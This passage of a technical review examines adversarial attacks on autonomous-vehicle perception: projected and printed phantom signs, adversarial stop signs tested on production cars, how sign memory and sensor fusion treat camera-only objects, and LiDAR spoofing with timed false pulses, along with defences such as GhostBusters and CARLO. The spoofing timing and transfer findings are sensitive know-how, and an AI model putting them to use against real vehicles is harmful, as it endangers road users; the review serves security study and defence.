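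*bAdvertisement* (2022) describes an attack that adds a traffic sign to a printed advertisement at the printing house, so securing a digital billboard's computer would not prevent it. The Mobileye 630 PRO identified the printed sign as a real one, and further tests showed that the device did not take a sign's colour or surroundings into account. The paper also pictures a Tesla that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light without any attack.

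### The makers' replies

The researchers wrote to Tesla and Mobileye between May and October 2019. Mobileye replied that a system which reports a picture of a sign is working properly. Tesla declined to comment because part of the work used an experimental stop-sign feature, which the researchers had enabled by changing the car's configuration. They left the stop-sign demonstration out of their paper and told Threatpost that the change had not affected the braking or steering.

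Tesla replied again after the billboard test, saying that Autopilot was only for a fully attentive driver with hands on the wheel. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, answered that people don't use it that way. A 2019 survey partly supports him, as nearly half of the drivers in it thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel while Autopilot was on.

Both replies leave the detection itself in place. Mobileye defended it as correct, and Tesla relied on the driver to deal with the consequences.

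### A defence that needs only the camera

Nassi and colleagues called their own defence GhostBusters. It examines each sign that the detector finds, using four small neural networks that receive different parts of the evidence:

- The context network sees the area around the sign, with the sign itself masked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
- The surface network sees the cropped sign in colour and looks for oddities such as bricks or leaves showing through.
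- The light network sees only brightness, because a projected sign tends to give off more light than a real one reflects.
- The depth network sees how each part of the picture shifts from one frame to the next as the car moves.

A fifth network combines their outputs to classify the sign as real or phantom. The 99.4 percent detection rate reported earlier comes from a test set of 5,108 images. One ordinary network trained for the same job detected 97.6 percent, also without rejecting a real sign. When the team added the defence to seven sign detectors, the attack's average success rate fell from about 90 percent to below 1 percent. Checking each sign took 1.2 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, which is fast enough for a moving car.

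The researchers set the decision threshold to produce no false alarms, so their absence is weaker evidence of reliability than it would otherwise be. If half of the test images showed real signs, zero errors in those images, about 2,550 in all, would still be compatible with a true error rate of up to 0.12 percent (three divided by the number of images, a standard rule of thumb). At that rate, a car that passes 500 signs a day could reject a real one every other day.

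The training data is a bigger limitation. The real signs came from night drives through a city, and the false ones from projections onto nine surfaces. A printed board in daylight reflects light much as a real sign does, so the light network would have little information to distinguish the two.

The depth network is weak at detecting phantom signs because real signs are flat too. It should do better with vehicles, because the near and far parts of a real lorry shift by different amounts as a car approaches, while all parts of a flat picture shift together. The defence might therefore work better against phantom vehicles, but the published tests cover only signs.

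### Adversarial signs on a test track

Attacking a production car's classifier is harder than showing the car a picture. In 2019, researchers at the automotive supplier Harman tried such an attack with altered speed limit signs. They designed each sign so that their own classifier would read it as a different limit, and hoped it would also fool the car's sign reader. They expected fewer than 5 percent of the signs to work.

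To avoid printing hundreds of signs, the researchers first showed about 1,500 candidates on a television, photographed them from several angles and distances, and ran the pictures through a second classifier. About 100 candidates fooled it in more than 90 percent of the usable views. The researchers chose some of these by hand, printed them at full size and placed them around a test track in the Negev desert. They drove past at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded the output of the car's sign reader.

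*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reports that about 40 percent of the printed signs fooled the car, and that those signs worked on almost every lap. All the printed signs were hand-picked from ones that had already passed a screening. The 40 percent also includes signs that made the sign reader freeze for about a minute, which the researchers counted as successes. They counted signs that the car ignored as failures.

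The test shows how an attacker can make up for a low transfer rate by screening many candidates with little effort before going near the car. Like the McAfee tape, though, these signs changed the label of a real object.

The same researchers describe an earlier study in which Tencent's Keen Security Lab switched on a Tesla's automatic wipers by showing the car a noise pattern on a screen. The effect is minor, but this is one of the few cases in which a meaningless pattern made a production car do something.

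### Thirty attempts, two successes

The largest test of printed patterns on production cars gave much weaker results. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, covers four car models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers agreed with the makers not to say which four, but said they are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

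All three attacks were hiding attacks, meant to stop the car from detecting a real stop sign or 25 mph sign. One came from Eykholt and colleagues, another from Zhao and colleagues, and the third dated from 2022. The researchers designed each pattern on two substitute detectors. One car recognized both kinds of sign and the other three recognized one kind each, giving five pairs of car and sign to attack. Three attacks, two substitutes and five pairs make 30 combinations, and the researchers drove past each one three times.

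The car noticed the sign every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and missed it every time in the other two. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers' tests of transfer between research models. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, the one that could read both kinds of sign. One used the pattern by Eykholt and colleagues, which had transferred only 18.9 percent of the time in its original tests. The 2022 attack had fooled an unnamed production car in earlier tests, but it failed against all four cars here.

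An attacker can't count on a pattern that works on research models to work on production cars too, but it may work perfectly on a particular car. Someone with one target car and a dozen designs to try would care far more about the two successes than about the average.

The low figure has several limitations. The researchers had to rebuild all three attacks because no code was available. Their estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the sign readers sold in the United States in 2023 assumes that one model can represent its whole brand. They also ran the tests on the roof of a car park at 5 mph (8 km/h), and speed matters a great deal because of how these cars store signs in memory.

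### Signs that the car remembers

Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they had passed it. The researchers held up a sign in front of a stationary car for one to three seconds, took it away and waited up to a minute. When they then drove past the spot, the three cars still behaved as if the sign were there. An ordinary tracker, by comparison, drops an object within about three seconds.

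The design makes sense for signs. A speed limit starts to apply where the sign stands, and these cars display it only as they pass that point. But it also means that a single good look is enough, and the consequences for an attacker are easy to calculate. Divide the approach to the sign into *m* segments, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let *x* be the attack's chance of success in each segment. A hiding attack has to succeed in every segment, while an appearing attack has to succeed in at least one:

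- hiding: *xᵐ*
- appearing: *1 − (1 − x)ᵐ*

If an attack has a 50 percent chance of working in each of five segments, hiding an object, which must work in all five, succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. Making an object appear, which must work in only one, succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent.

| Success in each of five segments | Hiding a real sign | Making a false sign appear |
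|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 67% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 80% | 33% | 99.97% |

The formulas treat the segments as independent. If an attack that fails in one segment tends to fail in all of them, the two figures are closer, as they were for the tracker that needed three detections in five frames.

Accounting for memory can reverse the ranking of two attacks. With full access to the detector, the hiding pattern by Zhao and colleagues worked about three times as often as their appearing pattern when counted frame by frame. After the researchers accounted for memory, the hiding pattern scored 45.1 percent and the appearing pattern 87.6 percent. When the patterns had to transfer to other detectors, the hiding pattern scored 12.4 percent and the appearing pattern 64.2 percent.

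The number of segments is *m = d/(vt)*, where *d* is the distance from which a car detects a sign, *v* is the car's speed and *t* is the time it needs to memorise the sign. If a sign is visible from 50 metres and the car needs one second, there are 22 segments at 5 mph, and an attack with a 50 percent chance in each has almost no chance of hiding the sign. At 30 metres per second there are fewer than two segments, so the chance of hiding the sign rises to about 31 percent, while the chance of making a false sign appear falls to 69 percent. The car-park test may therefore have made hiding look harder than it would be on a highway. But the experiments showed only that one second is enough, and if the cars need just a tenth of a second, there are still about 17 segments at highway speed.

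The same asymmetry applies to defences, because a defence against hiding only has to reveal the real sign in one segment, while a defence against false signs has to catch them in every segment where they appear.

### False signs on newer cars

Two groups have tested false signs on more recent cars, and both largely succeeded. In 2024, the first group asked text-to-image models for stop signs without the features people rely on, such as the red colour, the octagonal shape or the word "STOP". They chose 11 pictures that research detectors recognised with high confidence, printed them on ordinary paper and held them up to the windscreen camera of a Tesla Model 3. The car displayed a stop sign for 8 of the 11.

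Some of those pictures were blue, purple or green. Nobody had optimised them against the Tesla or any other detector, so the attack needed no gradient and no queries to the car. The attack probably worked because image generators reproduce subtle features that detectors respond to and people don't notice. The pictures were less reliable when the distance changed, and the researchers concluded that they may not be an immediate threat to a fast-moving car. In simulated scenes, Ma and colleagues found that such pictures without the word "STOP" fooled eight research detectors only 15.3 percent of the time on average.

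DiffSign, the method by Ma and colleagues, adds the optimisation that those pictures lacked. In 2025 they tested it on cars from two leading brands, which they don't name. One car couldn't read stop signs, so the team tested both cars with a disguised 5 km/h speed-limit sign, and the other car also with a disguised "children crossing" sign. They drove past each set-up ten times on a sunny afternoon, with the sign either ahead or to the side, and moved the car away after each pass to clear its memory. An observer in the back seat watched the displays, which showed the false sign in 97 percent of runs.

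This is the best evidence so far that a black-box attack can make a production car report something that isn't there. The team designed the patterns on a substitute detector, most people didn't see the stop-sign version as a real sign, and the attack worked on two brands. The contrast with the 6.67 percent for hiding also fits the memory formulas. However, the two studies used different attacks and different cars, so the whole difference can't be attributed to memory.

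The cars in this test only displayed the signs. A car would slow down for a false 5 km/h limit if its cruise control used the sign reader's output to set the speed. The cruise control in the 2016 Teslas that McAfee tested did follow a false limit.

### Why a vehicle is different from a sign

A false vehicle won't necessarily work just because a false sign does. A car can safely keep a sign in memory because the sign stays where it is, but if it kept a moving vehicle in memory for a minute, it would brake for traffic that had already driven away. Software therefore has to keep updating a vehicle's track and delete it when the detections stop.

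How much this helps depends on the rule for deleting tracks. Suppose a phantom vehicle fools the detector for half a second, or 15 frames, and the car brakes at 5 m/s² for as long as the track exists. With Apollo's thresholds of 4 detections to create a track and 6 misses to delete it, the track lasts 17 frames and the car slows by about 10 km/h, which would startle the passengers. With thresholds of 6 and 60, the track lasts 69 frames and the car slows by about 41 km/h, which is dangerous in dense traffic. To stop the car completely from highway speed, the attacker has to keep fooling the detector for several seconds, whereas a false stop sign has to fool it only briefly.

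Phantom signs and phantom vehicles also differ in where they have to appear. A sign normally stands beside the road and applies to everyone on it, so an attacker can put a false one on a wall, a billboard or the back of a van. A phantom vehicle has to seem to be in the lane, because one beside the road would only look like a parked car.

A vehicle also has a solid body that radar and LiDAR can detect. Neither sensor can read what is printed on a sign, so they do little to expose a false one. The Model X in the 2020 tests had a radar but still treated the projected pedestrian as real. Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla had chosen a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the camera alone could trigger braking. They didn't test cars with LiDAR, but Charlie Miller, then the lead autonomous vehicle security architect at the robotaxi company Cruise, said the attacks would not have worked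 on most of them.

### Which results rest on old hardware

The table lists the newest car for each reaction in these tests.

| What the car did | Car | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed a false speed limit or warning sign | two unnamed brands | 2025 |
| Missed a real stop sign | an unnamed model from 2023 or 2024 | 2025 |
| Displayed a false stop sign | Tesla Model 3 | 2024 |
| Stopped for a false stop sign | Tesla Model X, Hardware 3 | 2020 |
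| Slowed for a false pedestrian | Tesla Model X, Hardware 2.5 | 2020 |
| Steered along false lane lines | Tesla Model X, Hardware 2.5 | 2020 |
| Detected a false vehicle | Tesla Model X, Hardware 2.5 | 2020 |

The recent tests with phantom objects report effects only on the car's display. In the table, every case of a car braking or steering for something false dates from 2020, as does the only case of a false vehicle. Bhupathiraju and colleagues triggered emergency braking in 2026, but they used a pattern that changed the apparent distance of a real object.

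The 2020 results are a poor guide to current Teslas, which could be more or less vulnerable. Tesla has since removed the radar, so the cars have one less sensor that could show that a projected image isn't a real object. The company has also replaced the driving software many times, and a network trained on far more footage may or may not have learned to ignore projections.

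## What sensor fusion does with an object only the camera sees

The fifth premise is that the car's other sensors don't override the camera. In robotaxis that have them, LiDAR and radar usually cover the spot where the camera software reports a phantom, so the fusion software has to handle an object that neither of them has detected.

LiDAR's reading depends on how the phantom is displayed. A life-size photograph of a car on a board is solid, so LiDAR records a flat surface where the board stands. If a picture is projected onto an empty lane, LiDAR detects only the road surface, so its data don't support the camera's detection.

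### Merging separate detections

In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector and often its own tracker. The fusion software compares only their finished results:

1. It collects a list of objects from each sensor, with positions and sizes.
2. It matches objects across the lists if they are close together and similar in size.
3. It merges each matched group into one object, giving more weight to the sensor that measures a given property best.
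4. It applies a rule to every object that has no match.

A phantom that only the camera has detected reaches step 4 without a match, as it would in Baidu's Apollo. *Perception*, the documentation for Apollo 3.5, describes how the software fuses the tracks from five cameras, two radars and four LiDARs into a final list. The earlier Apollo 2.5 combined one camera with one radar and relied more on the camera for an object's sideways position.

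In Apollo, a camera detection can start a track without support from another sensor. The fusion settings list the sensors that may not create new tracks, and in one published copy that list includes the front radar but not the camera. A separate gatekeeper then filters the tracks, so a phantom with a track may still not reach the planner.

Apollo weighs the evidence for each object using Dempster–Shafer theory, according to Choe, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptions of Low-Cost Autonomous Driving*. Ordinary probability divides all belief between "a car is there" and "no car is there", but this theory adds a third share for "unknown". Suppose the camera puts 0.6 on a car and leaves 0.4 unknown. LiDAR has found nothing, so it puts *n* on no car and leaves 1 − *n* unknown. The theory's combination rule multiplies the shares, discards the contradictory part (0.6*n*) and rescales the rest.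 The belief that a car is there becomes:

*0.6(1 − n) / (1 − 0.6n)*

If the designers treat an empty LiDAR result as no information (*n* = 0), the belief stays at 0.6. It falls to 0.43 for *n* = 0.5 and to 0.13 for *n* = 0.9. These numbers are illustrative, but this design choice alone can determine whether the system keeps the phantom object.

Autoware, the other large open-source system, is stricter about camera-only objects. In its documented set-up with camera, LiDAR and radar, the camera-only detector is optional. If it is off, a phantom vehicle is never added to a separate list of camera-only objects.

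*Tracking Object Merger*, the documentation for an Autoware component that merges tracks, shows how a camera track can exist without being published. Each update sets the track's existence probability to a fixed value, 0.7 for LiDAR and 0.6 for radar or camera, and the software publishes a track only if that value is larger than 0.6. Camera-only tracks are therefore not published with these settings, but all of them would be if a developer raised the camera's value to 0.61.

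### Using one sensor to guide another

Some systems use the output of one sensor to decide where to look in the data from another. In a camera-first design, the camera detector draws a box around a supposed car. The software extends the box into the distance to form a pyramid-shaped region called a frustum. A second network then searches the LiDAR points inside the frustum for the car's exact position and size.

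When only the camera detects a phantom, the frustum contains no points from a car, but it usually contains points from the road or from something farther away. If the second network must produce one 3D box for every camera box, it might fit the 3D box to those points. It could then mistake a poster on a wall for a car at the wall's position, which is harmless unless the wall is in the self-driving car's path.

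Starting with LiDAR instead of the camera is safer against phantoms. One detection method in Autoware first groups the LiDAR points that don't belong to the ground into clusters, then combines the clusters with the camera's results. An object that only the camera sees has no cluster to label.

Some systems are an exception because they turn image pixels into virtual 3D points and add them to the LiDAR data. An altered image then produces false points, and a phantom can appear to have LiDAR support. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) calls these virtual points the weakest link of such designs.

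### Combining features inside one network

In feature-level fusion there are no separate lists to compare. One part of the network turns the images into features, which are numbers that describe patterns in the data, and another part does the same for the LiDAR points. Later layers mix both sets and output a single list of objects. In simplified form, a mixed feature *c* is a weighted sum of an image feature *a* and a LiDAR feature *b*:

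*c = w₁a + w₂b*

If an attacker changes *a* by *Δ*, then *c* changes by *w₁Δ*, regardless of what the LiDAR measured. The system can therefore detect a phantom that only the camera sees if *w₁Δ* is large enough. No written rule prevents this, and developers can't easily tell whether it will happen by inspecting a network with millions of weights.

LiDAR usually contributes more than the camera to a fusion network's detections. Cheng and colleagues compare published results for BEVFusion, a network that merges data from both sensors into a map seen from above. On a scale from 0 to 1, one version scored 0.333 for accuracy with cameras alone, 0.576 with LiDAR alone and 0.664 with both. Two of the six fusion networks that Cheng and colleagues tested start their search for objects from LiDAR features, which should make it harder to get them to draw a box around a phantom that only the camera sees.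 Both BEVFusion versions start from the combined camera and LiDAR features.

Autoware also offers BEVFusion, whose minimum confidence for a detection depends on distance. The documented minimum for a car within 50 metres is 0.1, so a phantom car could pass with a low score. The tracker would still have to confirm it.

Mixing can also make a network miss real objects when the sensor data conflict. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the LiDAR data by one second, BEVFusion missed a vehicle only 10 metres ahead. Developers can train a network to cope with missing or faulty LiDAR data, but it then has to learn to accept objects that only the camera detects, which is also what an attacker needs it to do.

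### Free-space evidence

LiDAR can provide positive evidence that a car seen only by the camera isn't there. If a pulse passes through the place where the car should be and bounces off something behind it, that part of the space is empty. A matt black car may absorb a pulse, but only its windows can let one through.

If a LiDAR is at height *H*, a pulse that passes through the phantom's supposed position at distance *Z* and height *h* reaches a flat road at distance *ZH / (H − h)*. With the LiDAR 2 metres up and a phantom at 60 metres, a pulse that passes through half a metre above the road lands at 80 metres, and one that passes through a metre above it lands at 120 metres. For a phantom at 200 metres, the same two heights give 267 and 400 metres. Pulses hit the road at a shallower angle the farther they travel, so echoes from those distances are unlikely. If no echo returns, the software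 has weaker evidence that the space is empty than an echo from the road beyond would provide.

The number of pulses that hit an object also falls with the square of its distance. If neighbouring pulses are 0.2 degrees apart in both directions, a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high receives about 60 of them at 60 metres but only five or six at 200 metres.

To see how much this matters, suppose the camera evidence has brought the odds of a real car to even. Suppose also that LiDAR would miss a real car 1 percent of the time at 60 metres and 40 percent of the time at 200 metres, and that it never reports a car where there is none. These rates are made up for illustration. If *p* is the probability of a real car before the LiDAR result and *m* is the miss rate, the probability after LiDAR has found nothing is:

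*pm / (pm + 1 − p)*

The probability drops from 50 percent to about 1 percent at 60 metres and to about 29 percent at 200 metres. The table also includes two cases with stronger camera evidence.

| Probability from the camera | After LiDAR finds nothing at 60 m | After LiDAR finds nothing at 200 m |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 29% |
| 90% | 8% | 78% |
| 99% | 50% | 98% |

A camera detection with a high enough confidence score can outweigh LiDAR data, especially at long range. This is a problem if the software treats that score as a true probability, because attackers design their patterns to raise it.

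The attacker also has few pixels to work with at long range, where LiDAR is weak. With the lens from the earlier examples, a life-size picture of a car is 18 pixels wide at 200 metres, and a 60-centimetre poster is only 6. By the time the picture is large and clear, LiDAR can probably show that the lane is empty.

Free-space checks are less reliable in practice than in this example. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested a check called CARLO, which rejects a detected object if many LiDAR points seem to have passed through it. CARLO was designed to catch false objects made of injected LiDAR points. At 30 metres, these objects got through about as often as they did without the check, because too few pulses crossed them. A camera-only phantom should be easier to reject, since it contains no false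 points.

A check that deletes phantoms can also delete real objects. An attacker could make the CARLO check reject a real vehicle 50 metres away about 40 percent of the time by injecting LiDAR points behind it. Another check, ShadowCatcher, looks for the empty "shadow" that a solid object leaves in the LiDAR data. When Hallyburton and colleagues combined it with four fusion systems, it wrongly rejected 64 to 97 percent of real objects, too many for any car to drive with. However, they had to rebuild the check, and its inventors had reported much better results, partly because they had tuned it on their test data.

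### Should the car wait for a second sensor?

A designer can require the sensors to agree before the car reacts, which suppresses phantoms but risks missing real obstacles. If the car instead brakes for anything any sensor reports, it will rarely miss an obstacle but will brake for every phantom that fools the camera. The next table shows the trade-off for a car with a camera, LiDAR and radar, assuming each sensor misses 2 percent of real obstacles and the misses are independent.

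| The car reacts if an obstacle appears to | Real obstacles missed | Reacts to a camera-only phantom |
|---|---|---|
| any one sensor | 0.0008% | yes |
| at least two sensors | 0.12% | no |
| all three sensors | 5.9% | no |

Requiring two sensors to detect an object could miss far more than 0.12 percent of obstacles in heavy spray, because real misses are not independent. Spray can affect the camera and LiDAR together, and older radar is unreliable for confirming stationary objects.

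Comparing the sensors can at least reveal that something is wrong, but Cheng and colleagues point out that it is unclear which sensor the car should then trust. Nassi and colleagues suspected that the Tesla in their 2020 tests followed a "better safe than sorry" policy, which amounts to the "any one sensor" rule.

The car doesn't always have to decide at once. At 30 metres per second, stopping for a stationary object requires a deceleration of 2.25 m/s² from 200 metres, 3.75 m/s² from 120 metres and 7.5 m/s² from 60 metres. A car that first detects a camera-only object at 200 metres can slow gently for two or three seconds while LiDAR collects better evidence. If the phantom first appears at 60 metres, the car has no time to wait, but LiDAR evidence is already strong at that distance. A sensible rule would require more agreement between the sensors at short range than at long range, provided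 LiDAR is working normally.

### False LiDAR points in line with a real car

In their review, Zhang and colleagues judged that a camera patch can create a false obstacle and trigger braking only in camera-only systems. They also gave the attack their lowest grade for continuity, meaning it works for only a single frame. The review lists just one paper on this type of attack, and of its 59 attacks on object detection or localization, only 4 had been evaluated under sensor fusion. The camera-only limit is plausible given how fusion works, but experiments have hardly tested it.

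Most of the direct evidence on how fusion handles a phantom that only one sensor detects comes from attacks on LiDAR. In a series of black-box attacks, Hallyburton and colleagues injected false points into the LiDAR data by imitating the laser pulses that return to the sensor, without tampering with the camera.

Simple spoofing, in which the attacker put fake LiDAR points where the camera saw no car, mostly failed against fusion. It succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on three of the four fusion systems tested this way, and less than 1 percent on some of them. The fourth was vulnerable, but nearly 40 percent of its detections were false even without an attack. The study didn't test phantoms that only the camera sees, but its results suggest that fusion would reject them at least as often, because these systems usually rely more on LiDAR.

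The researchers then placed the false points inside the frustum of a real car, in front of it or behind it. A single camera can't measure how far away an object is, so its detection of the real car also seemed to support the false points. The attack succeeded against all eight systems tested, three with LiDAR alone and five with camera–LiDAR fusion. In one example, the real car was 25 metres away and had 238 LiDAR points. Twenty false points 7 metres behind it were enough to make the system report the car at the false position.

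On the seven systems tested with recorded data, nearly 100 percent of target cars 15 to 40 metres away were "attackable", meaning that at least one combination of distance and number of points worked. An attacker on the road might not find such a combination on the first try.

A size check would catch some of these attacks. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide at 25 metres spans 144 pixels. To span the same 144 pixels at 32 metres, it would have to be 2.3 metres wide, which is too wide for an ordinary car but not for a lorry. At 50 metres, it would have to be 3.6 metres wide, which the software could easily reject.

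Hallyburton and colleagues also tested the effects over time. In a highway example, one second of false points made a car ahead seem to accelerate away, which would lead adaptive cruise control to speed up. In another test, false points in front of a real car made Apollo brake hard and stop in its lane. The researchers altered recorded data, ran Apollo on it and replayed the resulting commands in a simulator. In physical tests, they placed the points in line with a real car, but only with the laser equipment and the target LiDAR standing still.

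This attack can create a false object, but it needs a real car to supply the camera evidence. It is therefore a poor match for the original claim, in which the attacker fools the camera but gives the LiDAR nothing to detect.

### Patches and shapes that hide real objects

Attackers can also defeat fusion without a laser. *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) describes an object designed to sit on a car's roof. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes 3D-printed obstacles, and Cheng and colleagues used flat printed patches that affect only the camera. All three attacks hid real objects, and none made a false one appear.

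| Attack | What the attacker designed | Access to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelfattah and colleagues | shape and texture of an object on a car's roof | the model or a close copy | hid the car more than 50% of the time |
| Cao and colleagues | shape of a traffic cone, bench or toy car | full | hid the object from both sensors in at least 91% of scenes |
| Cheng and colleagues | a patch on the target object | full | cut the target's average confidence from 0.728 to 0.156 |

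The patches are the most relevant to a camera-only phantom because they show that changing the image alone can alter the fused result. Cheng and colleagues counted a detection as valid above a confidence of 0.3, so the average target's confidence fell well below the threshold even though LiDAR still measured the target correctly. In a partly physical test, they photographed people beside a real printed patch and combined the photographs with matching LiDAR recordings. The average detection confidence for the people fell from 0.672 to 0.217.

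A patch lying on the road could also hide other objects nearby, but only from the two BEVFusion networks. On the more vulnerable one, it cut the accuracy score from 0.824 to 0.353. The effect weakened quickly beyond 9 metres and was almost gone at 10.

Creating a phantom car with a patch may be harder than hiding a real one. To hide a real car, the attacker has to weaken evidence that both sensors supply. A phantom starts with no LiDAR evidence, so the image features would have to produce the whole detection. The equation for mixed features allows this, but Cheng and colleagues optimised their patches only to lower confidence scores.

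Fusion relies on at least one sensor being right. Cao and colleagues attacked that assumption by changing an object's shape, which affects both the camera image and the LiDAR points. They counted an attack as successful only if both detectors missed the object, so even a car that brakes for anything either sensor detects would have driven on. In simulation, Apollo hit the altered traffic cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

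The physical evidence is more limited. On a real road, LiDAR software detected a printed 75-centimetre cube in 1 of 108 frames and an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99. The researchers tested both sensors together only on a miniature road, where the altered cone escaped detection at 18 of 20 positions. Designs made for one combination of models worked on others about 75 percent of the time, so an attacker might be able to design the object using a substitute model. The detectors date from 2021 or earlier, and the fusion systems tested did not include radar.

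A solid shape is of little use for making a phantom because it is a real obstacle, like a panel standing in the lane. To put a phantom in an empty lane, the attacker has to give LiDAR or radar a false signal that matches the false image.

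## Making LiDAR and radar report the same false object

An adversarial image can't make an empty stretch of road return a laser pulse, however well it fools the camera software, so attacking the image classifier doesn't give the attacker a way to create a false LiDAR object. To create one, the attacker has to interfere with how the sensor measures distance, which takes separate equipment and knowledge of how that model of LiDAR works.

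### A false echo has to arrive at the right moment

A LiDAR converts the delay *t* of an echo into a distance:

*d = ct/2*

Here *c* is the speed of light. An object 60 metres away returns an echo after 400 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and each additional metre adds 6.7 nanoseconds. The object's direction is the direction the laser was pointing when it fired.

If another laser pulse reaches a LiDAR sensor while it is waiting for an echo, the sensor may record a point where there is nothing. The arrival time sets the distance, so a false pulse that arrives 10 nanoseconds late puts the point 1.5 metres too far away. A phantom car needs dozens of such points, each matched to a different firing of the LiDAR.

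An attacker who waits for each LiDAR pulse before replying can't make a phantom appear closer to the car than they are. If the attacker is 100 metres ahead of the car, the pulse takes 333 nanoseconds to reach them and the reply takes another 333 to return, so the false point appears at 100 metres or more. For a point at 20 metres, the false pulse has to arrive 133 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires, so the attacker has to send it 200 nanoseconds before the LiDAR fires. This requires predicting when the LiDAR will fire, which is possible with older LiDARs because they fire in a fixed, repeating pattern.

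### The first attempts produced no obstacle

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tested whether false points are enough to make driving software report an obstacle. They produced the points on a real LiDAR indoors, merged them into recordings from Californian roads and ran the result through Apollo's LiDAR software. Apollo didn't report an obstacle when they replayed the points unchanged, placed them at 100 different angles around the car, or tried 100 random shapes 4 to 6 metres from it.

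The likely reason is that the points were too few and covered too narrow an angle. The team could reliably produce about 60 points within 8 degrees, whereas a real car just ahead returns about 2,000 points across 15 degrees.

The researchers then used their full access to Apollo's detector to search for arrangements of points that would fool it, and about 75 percent of attempts succeeded. In Apollo's simulator, the phantom made a moving car brake suddenly and kept a car stopped at a red light from setting off again. This attack exploited a weakness in a neural network that processed LiDAR points, not images.

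The arrangements also failed to transfer to other detectors. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) used the same method in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* to make 20 arrangements that fooled a later version of Apollo's detector, but none of them fooled either of two other detectors.

### A few points can pass for a car

Sun and colleagues found a black-box method by asking why 60 points could be enough. A real car may return only a few points because it is far away or mostly hidden, and detectors have to recognise such cars. A nearby, unobstructed car should return many more, but the detectors didn't account for this difference. When the researchers moved the points from 100 partly hidden cars and 100 distant ones to an open spot 5 to 8 metres ahead, all three detectors reported every one as a car.

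An attacker can therefore copy the points of a partly hidden car without knowing anything about the detector. Copying more than 60 points worked over 80 percent of the time on all three detectors, across about 15,000 recorded scenes. However, nearly all the point patterns were only edits to recordings. The team produced just two with a real laser, in a laboratory, and later added them to the recordings. The detectors also used LiDAR alone, so the phantom was never checked against a camera image.

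### Checking for gaps and shadows

Sun and colleagues also designed CARLO, the free-space check that Hallyburton and colleagues later tried on fusion systems. One of its two measures is:

*g = points behind the box / all points in the direction of the box*

*g* is small for a real car. It is large for a phantom that has 60 points where a real car would have 2,000, because about 97 percent of the pulses continue to whatever is behind it. CARLO's second measure is how much of the box the laser has shown to be empty.

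In Sun and colleagues' own tests, CARLO reduced the attack's average success rate to 5.5 percent. Up to 0.5 percent of the objects it rejected were real cars. The researchers considered these errors harmless because the cars were all at least 40 metres away, but a car at highway speed covers 40 metres in 1.3 seconds.

Both measures rely on the phantom having gaps. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) filled those gaps on one older sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16. They injected more than 6,000 points, which replaced over 98 percent of the real measurements across an angle of 83 degrees. The injected points could form a complete car, a person or even text. A phantom this dense also hides the real points behind it, so it casts a convincing shadow. Sun and colleagues had expected that if an attacker could inject around 1,500 points, no detector could tell the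 phantom from a real car, and they thought braking would then be the safer choice.

### Newer LiDARs are harder to predict

Most earlier research had used the VLP-16. Sato and colleagues studied nine LiDARs and could draw a chosen shape only on the VLP-16. Another older Velodyne fires two lasers at once, so each false pulse created a pair of points at the same distance.

Some newer LiDARs vary when they fire, and some send pulses in pairs and accept an echo only if its two pulses are correctly spaced. Both features hinder an attacker, though manufacturers introduced them to stop LiDARs on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other.

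Random timing scatters false points but doesn't block them. On one newer sensor, the team injected more than 19,000 points but couldn't control where any of them appeared. The team reports a typical scatter of 1.5 to 110 metres, depending on the sensor, though applying *d = ct/2* to the firing intervals listed in the study gives about half these distances. On a sensor with coded pulses, only 113 false points got through, by chance.

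The researchers then simulated these effects to test whether a detector would still report a car. The next table gives their results for PointPillars, a widely used LiDAR detector, trained on five sets of driving data.

| Training data | Success with fixed timing | Average success with random timing |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
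| Apollo | 88% | 10% |

Random timing is a strong defence for some versions of the detector and useless for others. The version trained on nuScenes could recognise a car from as few as 10 points, which helps it find real cars that are mostly hidden but also makes it easy to fool. However, the test used a lenient standard for success, counting any reported box that overlapped the intended position, however slightly, so some of the successes may have been boxes of the wrong size or partly in the wrong place.

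The detector versions that best resisted false objects were also the easiest to make miss real ones. Tuning a detector to ignore false objects may therefore make it miss more real obstacles, as can requiring two sensors to agree.

Pulse coding at its current strength reduced injection success by only about 3 percent in the simulation. That figure assumes, in the attacker's favour, that the hundred or so points that get through all lie on the intended shape.

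The study could not include Waymo's robotaxi LiDARs because they are not for sale, so it provides little evidence about the cars that carry most driverless passengers in the United States.

### Road tests at 60 km/h

Earlier physical tests had used LiDARs that stood still or moved at walking pace. A team with several of the same members then described a roadside system that could aim at the LiDAR on a car's roof from 110 metres away while the car drove at 60 km/h (Sato, Suzuki et al., *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, NDSS security conference, 2025). At that distance, an aiming error of one degree misses by nearly 2 metres.

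A person drove the car in the fast tests, and the LiDAR only recorded data. Software controlled the vehicle only in separate, much slower tests.

| Test | Speed | Driver | LiDAR | Result |
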